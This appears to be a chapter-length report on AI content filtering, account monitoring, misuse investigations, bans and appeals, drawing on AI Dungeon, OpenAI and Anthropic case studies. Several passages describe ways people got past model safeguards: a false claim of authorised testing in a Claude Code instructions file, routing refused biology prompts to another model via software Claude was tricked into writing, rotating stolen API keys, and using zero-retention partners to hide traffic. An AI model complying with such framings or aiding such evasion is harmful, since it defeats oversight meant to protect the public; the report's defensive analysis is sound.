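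To find the causes, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the name of a minority group for that of a majority group in thousands of otherwise identical sentences. Most minorities' names raised the hate score, especially "gay". OpenAI's service showed the least bias of the five. The researchers also read about 2,000 misclassified texts. Many of the false flags were neutral descriptions of a group, replies arguing against hate, or slurs that members of a group had reclaimed for themselves. The hateful texts that the services missed often contained positive words such as "lucky" or "brave", or referred to the target group indirectly. A filter that blocks on these scores could therefore let through a carefully worded attack and block replies that argue against it.

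Better thresholds might have prevented some of these errors. OpenAI's accuracy on SBIC was 67.4%, but its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds, was 81.1%. Only Perspective offered developers much guidance on setting the threshold.

Tests of newer systems point to a similar trade-off. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared general-purpose language models used as moderators with four dedicated safety classifiers. The general models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average. The dedicated classifiers all wrongly flagged fewer, but could miss more of the harms outside the categories they were designed for. A model may raise few false alarms simply because it flags little. One model with few false alarms passed a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

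Hate speech has attracted most of this outside scrutiny. According to *SITO*, vendors mostly use their own data to evaluate tools for detecting fraud and protecting children. ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the *SITO* audit as an independent assessment of one such tool, Tuteliq, in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. That is better than a vendor's own test, but a developer comparing fraud detectors still has few independent results to use.

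### AI Dungeon

The harm false flags can do to users became clear in 2021, when the Utah startup Latitude hurriedly added a filter to its game AI Dungeon. Players typed what their character did, and a model wrote what happened next. The game began in December 2019 with GPT-2 and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted it as an example of its models' creative potential, and it attracted more than 20,000 players a day.

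OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of such stories from what players had published and approached OpenAI itself. Both companies agreed that the content had to stop. Latitude says OpenAI gave it a choice between writing its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

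The filter flagged harmless text and missed prohibited content. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that it flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after a swear word, and blocked a scene in another story where a mother hugged her children goodbye. Other players posted examples of prohibited content it had missed.

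Base rates help explain this. Children, ages and swear words are common in ordinary fiction, and these stories also included a lot of legal adult content. A player who exploited a security flaw to download stories found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. A crude filter that looked for signs of sex near signs of a child would have matched a huge number of innocent passages.

The first version of Latitude's filter banned players automatically on the basis of these unreliable flags. Latitude later admitted that some of the bans were mistakes, and acknowledged that it had banned players for text they hadn't written. The model had written some of the offending text unprompted. The stories Latitude had used to fine-tune it contained unsafe material, and so, according to Latitude, did OpenAI's base model. A filter that scores a whole story without recording who wrote each sentence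 cannot avoid this error.

Human review, the usual remedy for low precision, caused a second revolt among players, who had assumed that their adventures were private. Latitude's staff read flagged private stories, and if a flag seemed correct, they might read the same player's other stories. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, said this happened in "very few cases". One player wrote on Reddit that they used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse. At the precision in the table's first column, reviewers read about 28 innocent texts for every harmful one. The innocent texts in Latitude's game were often people's sexual fantasies, so reading them was probably a more serious intrusion than reading customer-service chats.

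Building filters exposed players too. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling sexual content involving children for an OpenAI supplier. Latitude says it did not know OpenAI had shared the stories. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player.

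By the time Wired reported on the revolt, OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use OpenAI's own filter. In August the companies agreed on a less strict arrangement. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories. Players got slower responses but fewer interruptions. The arrangement kept OpenAI's models from writing the prohibited text, but Latitude now decided whether another model would write it.

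The game later moved its controls from the player to the model. According to its guidebook, AI Dungeon now generates several possible responses to each input, and if one fails the filter it can show another. Nobody reviews the failures, and private single-player stories never lead to a suspension or a ban. A false flag therefore has almost no effect on the player, so Latitude can set a fairly strict threshold. The drawback is that someone who repeatedly tries to produce abusive material in private faces no consequences from Latitude.

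### Required and optional filtering

According to Wired, OpenAI required most of its early customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. OpenAI applied this requirement through its approval process, in which reviewers considered content filtering along with other safeguards. The filter was never built into the model's replies. In a policy from the years of application review, OpenAI reminded people experimenting with its models that they were using "the raw model", which did not filter out biased or negative responses, and pointed them to a free filter they could add.

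OpenAI stopped registering applications in November 2022 and so lost the obvious chance to check whether a developer had added a filter. As of 2026, it recommends its free Moderation endpoint but accepts a developer's own filter as an alternative. Developers decide how to tune the filter and, in practice, whether to include one at all.

Microsoft's Azure service, by contrast, filters both prompts and answers by default for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and sorts what it finds into severity levels. Customers can choose which levels to block, separately for prompts and answers, but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off. OpenAI has also begun to run some checks that don't depend on the developer. Its *Safety checks* describes classifiers that examine requests to GPT-5 and later models, currently mainly for dangerous biology and chemistry. If a user seems suspicious,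 OpenAI can hold back a streamed answer until it finishes further checks.

A good argument for having the provider run the filter is that many developers have no moderation staff and would never label a test set. A default filter protects their users anyway, and the provider can improve it for everyone at once. OpenAI exempted AI Dungeon from its filters and was later embarrassed by the product, which suggests that at least some developers need more than advice.

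One argument against a mandatory filter is that the provider cannot know what each product is for. OpenAI's filter was too strict for an adventure game, and the same settings might be too lenient for a homework helper. A provider's mistake also affects every product, including those whose developers would have noticed it in their own traffic. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing in others, so a mandatory filter may be weakest in the languages where developers have the most reason to replace it. Automated scoring adds little privacy risk, since the provider already receives the text in order to answer it, but passing samples to labellers adds a great deal, as Latitude's players discovered.

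Microsoft's arrangement handles most of these problems better than a purely optional endpoint. Careless developers get a filter by default, and those with unusual needs can adjust it or ask for an exemption. The provider has good reason to keep control over severe harms such as help with biological weapons, because few products need that content and one developer's lax threshold could endanger people who never used the product. The developer usually knows better than the provider how much violence or profanity its product should allow.

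An optional filter offers no protection against developers who misuse the model themselves, because someone building a tool for sending spam will not install a filter against spam. Making the Moderation endpoint compulsory would not stop that person either, since the endpoint has no category for spam.

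## Monitoring accounts and investigating misuse

A provider has to look at the whole account to catch a spammer whose messages all pass the moderation filter. An investigator working out what a customer is doing with the model can use evidence that no single message contains, such as how often the account repeats a request, who pays for the account, where it connects from and which other accounts share that connection.

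### From texts to accounts

In April 2026 a studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps on Anthropic's Claude. It advertised the service as fully human, but Claude was playing about three quarters of the people whose profiles users saw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas generated about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Anthropic found that neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any individual exchange. The instructions forbade the personas to admit that they were automated, but a harmless role-playing game might include the same rule.

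Investigators often need to look beyond a single account to recognize misuse. A person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Each time, their software requested 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The total was at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. That is between three and four batches per account, far too few for a cap on volume to stop, but investigators could link the accounts because the batches had an identical format.

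Networks of accounts used to copy models are much larger. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and some developers do this covertly with models whose owners forbid it. Anthropic attributes one such campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says another Chinese company, Moonshot, relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an occasional customer might send.

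Several people can also use one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A thief can also share an account with its owner. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. If Anthropic had banned every account used in the campaign, it would have cut off the owners' own products.

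Investigators look for evidence that connects accounts or suggests who controls them, though most such evidence could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese through VPNs, which hide where a user connects from. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes others active during mainland Chinese business hours.

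| Evidence | What investigators took it to suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese, sent through a VPN | Comments on US tariffs came from China | A Chinese speaker abroad who values privacy |
| Activity during Chinese business hours | English comments and Spanish news articles came from China | An office worker in the same time zone |
| Logins through proxies that banned accounts had used | A new account belonged to a reseller | Strangers who use the same commercial service |
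| Near-identical articles on many news sites within three minutes | One operator ran all the sites | Newspapers that republish the same agency report |

None of these would justify a ban by itself. The accounts in the tariff case also wrote short comments and drew political cartoons about US policy, edited work reports, and asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. An office worker might do any one of these things, but together they look like a job in propaganda.

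### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the work of its investigators into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that the company scans prompts, answers and uploads in ChatGPT with automated tools, including an internal version of its Moderation endpoint. Users can also report chats shared with them, and software and trained staff review the reports. A flag usually leads only to a warning or a blocked answer. OpenAI bans accounts for egregious behaviour in what it calls a very limited set of circumstances.

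Outside tips matter most when the requests look harmless. In 2025 Anthropic found a large number of accounts that North Koreans were using to hold remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences and earn money for the regime. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), 61% of their activity was building web pages and other user interfaces, and another 26% was general programming. No classifier could have distinguished this work from that of honest programmers. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more through privately shared intelligence.

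A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenary group, also led Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to write daily material for a radio station in the capital. The project helped confirm who was involved. Most of the material looked like the work of a local journalist, but the account was also used to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

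Investigators may have to review thousands of conversations from a suspect account. Anthropic has used two methods from its own research to do this. Clio groups similar conversations and describes each group. Hierarchical summarisation summarises each conversation separately and then summarises the summaries. If an investigator applied hierarchical summarisation to the 300 invented comments on a bypass, the first round would produce 300 nearly identical lines about a resident's opinion of a road, and the second would describe someone inventing residents to comment on it.

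Attribution depends heavily on the operators' mistakes. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so employees of Iranian state propaganda bodies registered using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation, and produced documents with official footers. Anthropic never confirmed who had paid the French advertising agency behind the 70 fake local news sites. The sites had published 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically supporting its government. This may point to that government as the client, but a mining company with interests in the country might have wanted the same articles. Anthropic also now considers technical skill a poor clue to an operator's identity, because a model can supply it to an amateur.

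Investigators who know which organisation is behind a group of abusive accounts can look for its other accounts. A provider that only bans the accounts it has already found may not stop the misuse. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. But a wrong attribution does more harm than a wrong ban, especially when the provider publishes the organisation's name.

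After a ban, investigators try to make the next case easier to detect. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic stopped a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data and extort money from possibly 17 or more organisations. The criminal had claimed, in a file of standing instructions for the tool, that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic began to develop a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method to its routine checks. Such a classifier has to distinguish criminals from authorised security testers, who give the model similar instructions.

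People also adapt to what the classifiers catch. One platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a prohibited biology prompt reached Claude. They got Claude to write much of this software by describing it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

Providers share their findings partly because each sees only a fragment of an operation. The dating studio used one company's model for conversation and others' for editing photos and suggesting replies, and Anthropic passed its evidence to those companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian marketing operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier, and which was also using other companies' tools to make videos. A social network normally notices a campaign when posts start to appear, whereas a model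 provider may see it during planning but can't follow it once the text leaves the platform.

### What investigations need to know

To monitor accounts and investigate misuse, a provider has to store what customers write, link it to an account, and keep records of payments, phone numbers and connections. How long it keeps this data limits what it can find. If a provider deletes conversations after a month, it will have none to review when it receives a tip about a campaign from several months earlier.

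Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their text. One platform used a service of this kind to hide its traffic. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found that the platform had dozens of users, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

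Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer advanced help with biology only if it knows who the users are and keeps some data about what they do. That condition is reasonable for research that might start a pandemic, but the same reasoning gives much weaker support for keeping the conversations of a law firm or a hospital, which may want zero retention to protect clients and patients.

Investigators also see the activity of people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the dating case, some of the sampled exchanges came from victims who had told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress. To understand the operation, the company had to examine messages that these people thought they were sending to a romantic partner.

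Some of the people whose data Anthropic received didn't know they were using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and used the answers. The forwarded text included a technology company's strategic plans and working passwords for a Russian government database. Those customers never agreed to Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic has published descriptions of what several of them were working on, without naming them.

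Automated summaries reduce how much of users' text a human investigator reads. This would have helped the AI Dungeon players whose private stories Latitude's staff read. But the provider still has to keep the original text, and an investigator needs to check at least some of it before taking action, because a summary can be wrong.

### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI built its first rules and detection tools around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political text and, later, malware written with Codex, its programming model. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors, and their misuse was more varied than it had expected. It included medical spam and racist role-play, which OpenAI had emphasized less in its forecasts than influence operations. OpenAI had foreseen some of these uses but not how common they would be. It also admitted that it had been slower to act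 where it had no clear policy.

The finding doesn't show that propaganda was rare, because propaganda can be hard to detect. Racist role-play is full of words that a content filter can detect, while a competent propagandist's article can pass for a newspaper column. OpenAI had also chosen its early customers from a waitlist and reviewed their products, which may have kept some propagandists out. Still, the team was looking for political manipulation and kept finding pill advertisements, which is probably some evidence of what people wanted the model for. Outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence is without a count for each type of misuse.

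The practical lesson was to let investigators look for misuse that nobody had predicted. Someone who looks into an unusual burst of similar requests might find an advertisement for a fake cure, which a classifier for misleading political text would miss.

In 2022 OpenAI was considering whether to publish statistics on safety incidents. Since 2024 it has regularly published case studies of operations it has stopped. The first, a joint effort with Microsoft in February 2024, covered five government-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models mostly for routine jobs such as translation, looking up public information and finding errors in code. Microsoft was already tracking all five, so the investigators knew whom to look for.

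In May 2024 OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* reported on three months of work against political campaigns that hid who was behind them. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and proofread. OpenAI said years of detailed reporting by social networks and independent researchers had made its investigations possible. The operations were fairly crude and had little effect, but Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against giving the report too much weight.

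His warning also applies to the later reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, but this total includes only those OpenAI had found and chosen to describe. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it had identified, rather than typical misuse. For several of them, it says only that "internal detections" led to the accounts, so outsiders can't judge which signals work.

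The two companies do agree that an influence operation's success depends on access to an existing audience, which a language model can't supply. Both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to six. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases got little or no genuine response. The operations that reached real audiences used channels that already had them, such as Russian state broadcasters. In October 2026, OpenAI found that false stories in established news outlets had spread further than posts from fake accounts.

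### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure how misuse is changing overall, which case studies can't show. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. For each one, the researchers summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

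Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding components for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which suits a provider that wants to intervene before there is a victim. Adding also means that the score does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

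Most users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method, because impact raises the score and someone already moving through a victim's network has had an impact.

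The number of techniques an account used did not reliably indicate how dangerous it was. The typical account used 16. A group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 for espionage against governments and critical infrastructure used 30 and got the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques would miss this, so Anthropic is developing signals to detect long chains of automated actions.

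Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but selection may explain more of it. They included only accounts with enough detail to map, and a user whom the safeguards stopped at the first request leaves very little. If the safeguards became better at stopping crude attempts early, the remaining accounts would look more dangerous even if attackers had not changed. They also claim that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, but they support this with shares of a selected sample, which can't show growth in numbers.

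There is evidence that users' behaviour changed in the second half of the year. They asked less often for help with building tools or phishing, and more often for help with finding accounts and extracting data inside a network. But the typical number of techniques stayed at 16, and users still generally used models more before a break-in than after it.

### A Russian research centre and its paperwork

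On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts from Russia and Iran that were running what it called "false front" operations. OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark. Its main front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Someone using the false name Mia Clark hired, paid and directed researchers in Latin America, as Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. According to OpenAI, the researchers did not know who they were working for.

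KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, and that fake material was a minority of the workload. They also used it to translate and edit documents.

Four hypothetical requests, of the kinds these accounts sent, show why a filter might miss this misuse. One asks for a translation of an email inviting a school to hold an event about Ukraine. Another asks for clearer instructions for a researcher who will interview an expert. The third asks for a list of recent political incidents in Bolivia, and the fourth asks the model to turn notes into a monthly report. None of them contains hate, violence or instructions for a crime, and a school, university or embassy might send any of them.

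The account's history changes what the requests mean. The person writing to the school claims to be a local education official but reports to a manager in Russia, and also directs researchers who think they work for an independent centre. The list of incidents is for the operators' monthly report, in which they intend to take credit for things they had nothing to do with. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI's finding that the operators asked for help doing this.

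The reports helped investigators because a person reading them could learn the name of the front organisation, what its operators claimed to have done, and which public websites to check. A moderation classifier has no category for a routine office memo. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators' attempt to save work had helped to get them caught.

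OpenAI could not assume the reports were true, since people have good reason to exaggerate when writing to their superiors. In one, the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. OpenAI could check this claim because a Peruvian news outlet had reported on one such event. A Polish outlet had picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament had responded by proposing an entry ban on people who support Bandera. OpenAI could not confirm all the other claims, which included attempts to spread fake "leaked" recordings in Bolivia.

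OpenAI rated the operation a five on the Breakout Scale, the first five it has given since it began publishing these reports. The rating reflects comments by politicians and does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. It also does not show that ChatGPT made the propaganda more effective, because people had done most of the important work. Lautman notes that the centre had published more than 60 articles, many with original research. By contrast, the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, published copied research under the names of people who hadn't written it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed the institute's Russian promoters in August. Outsiders can detect copying by comparing texts, but they can't detect an operation from the text of an honest article by a researcher it has deceived.

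The Iranian operation used the model more directly, to polish articles about the war between the US and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Freelance writers ask for the same kind of help every day, so to detect the deception, an investigator would have to notice that the same few accounts were writing as seven different people. OpenAI thought the work was consistent with a company running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the company.

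## Warnings, bans, appeals and reports to authorities

A provider that finds a violation can block a single answer without acting on the account, send a warning, withdraw a feature, suspend the account or close it permanently. In a few cases it also reports the violation to the authorities. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's past violations as factors in the choice.

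### Choosing between a warning and a ban

A provider may close an account after a single violation if it is severe enough. OpenAI's 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, gives uploading child sexual abuse material as an example of conduct that can end an account. For lesser violations, software kept a history of each account and warned users that they might lose their accounts. If the misuse continued, OpenAI could block the user from one or all of its services.

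The provider also has to consider how strong its evidence is. Weak evidence is enough for a warning but not for a ban. If waiting for better evidence would be dangerous, the provider can suspend the account immediately, as long as it investigates afterwards.

Repetition is useful evidence of intent. Curiosity may explain one request for a phishing email, but probably not fifty, each in the name of a different bank. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than repeated violations, though, because mistaken flags fall disproportionately on people such as nurses and crime novelists. OpenAI reported that in 2024 the violations behind a termination had typically gone through manual review, which reduces the risk of banning someone over mistaken flags.

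Companies with many end users need different treatment from individuals. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. If 0.04% of prompts break the rules, a homework app that handles a million prompts a month will produce 400 violations, while a person who sends 500 will usually produce none. A fixed limit of 50 violations would penalise the app for being popular. A limit of 1% of traffic would be fairer, but a spammer could send 9,000 messages through the app without pushing it over the limit.

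OpenAI asks developers to send a safety identifier with each request. If the 9,000 messages all carry the same identifier, the provider can ask the company to remove that one user, and the pupils can keep using their homework helper. This only works if the developer is honest, since a dishonest one can invent as many identifiers as it likes.

### What a ban does

A ban cuts off access immediately and makes it harder for the user to return. They may need a new email address, phone number and payment card, and perhaps someone else's passport. That may be enough to stop a teenager who was testing the limits. Organised groups treat bans as routine, and both the covert virology platform and the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba returned soon after they were banned. A banned user can also switch to another company's model or download one.

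OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban can extend to the same user's other accounts and that the company tries to detect new ones. Both measures work only if OpenAI can recognise that the accounts belong to the same person.

A ban also prevents the provider from seeing what the person does next. An investigator who leaves a spammer's account open for a week may discover twenty more accounts that belong to the same operation. Leaving a data thief's account open that long would be much harder to defend, because victims would be harmed while the investigator gathered information.

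### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
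| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The ban figures don't measure the number of dangerous users, and they aren't directly comparable across the three periods because the stated grounds for a ban changed. Anthropic named violations of its Usage Policy as the only ground for the first period (Anthropic, 2025) and the second (Anthropic, 2025). For the third, it added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). The third total can therefore include both a person who signs up from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude and someone who writes ransomware.

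The largest jump came between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, when bans rose almost eightfold. The wider grounds don't explain it, because Anthropic (2026) listed the same grounds as six months earlier. The company doesn't break down bans by reason, but it may have had more users or better detection. Mass registration is another likely cause, because a single reseller or distillation campaign can open thousands of accounts, and each one Anthropic closes counts as a separate ban.

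Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day. If a person had spent one minute on each, the work would have taken 190,000 hours, or more than 200 people working full time over that period, so software probably made most of the decisions alone. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals would have occupied about 70 people for the same six months.

The share of appeals that succeed is an unreliable estimate of the share of bans that are mistakes. In early 2026, 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The same error rate across all bans would mean that Anthropic had wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. But people who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal than someone who has lost one of 5,000 fake accounts, which suggests that the true rate is lower. Some of the 42,000 bans reversed on appeal may also have been correct, since a company may reinstate someone who did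 break a rule. However, appeals can also miss wrongful bans, because many people who lose an account unfairly just open one somewhere else, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Automated bans may have become less accurate, or the mix of cases may have changed. For example, a user whom Anthropic wrongly placed in an unsupported country can prove the mistake more easily than one who has to explain what they meant by a suspicious prompt.

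OpenAI's figures don't allow a comparison. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child-safety reports but no total for bans, and its European reports cover only users in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings under the heading for suspensions of service, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The number of "suspensions" therefore overstates the number of people suspended.

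### Wrongful bans

A person who has lost an account needs to know why in order to appeal. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of its reasons. A provider has a legitimate reason to be vague, because a spammer who learns which pattern gave them away will change it. But a novelist who is told only that they violated a policy has no specific accusation to dispute. The provider could name the rule and the approximate date without describing its detection methods, which would help the novelist much more than the spammer.

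Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, but they must log in with the banned account to open it. Anthropic has warned on its help page of slow replies because of a recent launch and a rise in email. A week's wait is a much more serious problem for someone who uses Claude for work than for someone who uses it to plan holidays. Banned users can delete their accounts and may be able to export their data, though Anthropic can restrict the export depending on the violation.

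Mistaken enforcement against an organisation affects members who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic can put an organisation on hold for unusual activity even when a member's own account is in good standing. The member sees which organisation is on hold and can request a review. Such a hold can stop work for everyone at a business that depends on a single provider, so the provider has good reason to contact an established customer before it acts, unless the harm is urgent.

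Users in the EU have somewhat stronger rights. Under the Digital Services Act they can challenge certain moderation decisions through the provider's complaints system, and the law also provides for out-of-court settlement. Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that in August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to meet further duties. These include assessing the service's risks to fundamental rights and to public security, so the regulator could examine either excessive or insufficient enforcement.

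### Safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards have to send prompts that resemble misuse, such as a request for help with a scam. A ban harms them more than it harms criminals, because a university researcher works under their own name and can't respectably return under a false one. The fear of losing an account can also deter researchers from testing a product or publishing an embarrassing result.

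Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a provider promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. These promises offer little protection if the provider alone decides who counts as a researcher, so they suggested that providers let independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or at least offer a fair and transparent appeal.

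Criminals could claim the same protection. The extortionist whom Anthropic stopped in 2025 had told Claude Code that the work was authorised security testing. Outside vetting largely addresses this problem, because it happens before the research and doesn't depend on what someone types into a prompt. It is less help to independent testers with no institution behind them.

Providers have since offered narrower arrangements. In 2024 Anthropic began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and its Cyber Verification Program now lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. These programs help those who are admitted, but the company still chooses the participants and sets the terms, so they do little for a researcher who wants to study something the company would prefer not to have studied.

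### Reports of child sexual abuse

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. These numbers depend partly on how many people use each service, what they upload and how the company searches, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's users behave worse.

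Most of Anthropic's reports (12,614) came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A classifier that looks for new material produced another 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Anthropic describes this scanning as covering its own products, which leaves out those that developers build on its API.

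Anthropic's count rose from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 613, then 5,005, then 15,079, but the first three figures are for pieces of content and the last is for reports. The company also began detecting new images as well as matching known ones. The figures are therefore a poor measure of whether abuse is increasing.

The duty to report is workable largely because the evidence is clear. A match with a known image leaves little doubt about what the file is, and possessing it is already a crime. OpenAI has a human moderator review material that its classifiers flag before making a report. Threats of violence are much harder to judge, because the violence hasn't happened and most people who write about killing someone never do it.

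### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. At least 25 people were injured, according to a press report copied in the AI Incident Database.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal first reported the ban, and OpenAI confirmed it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the sequence of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. Software detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it,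 because it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral.

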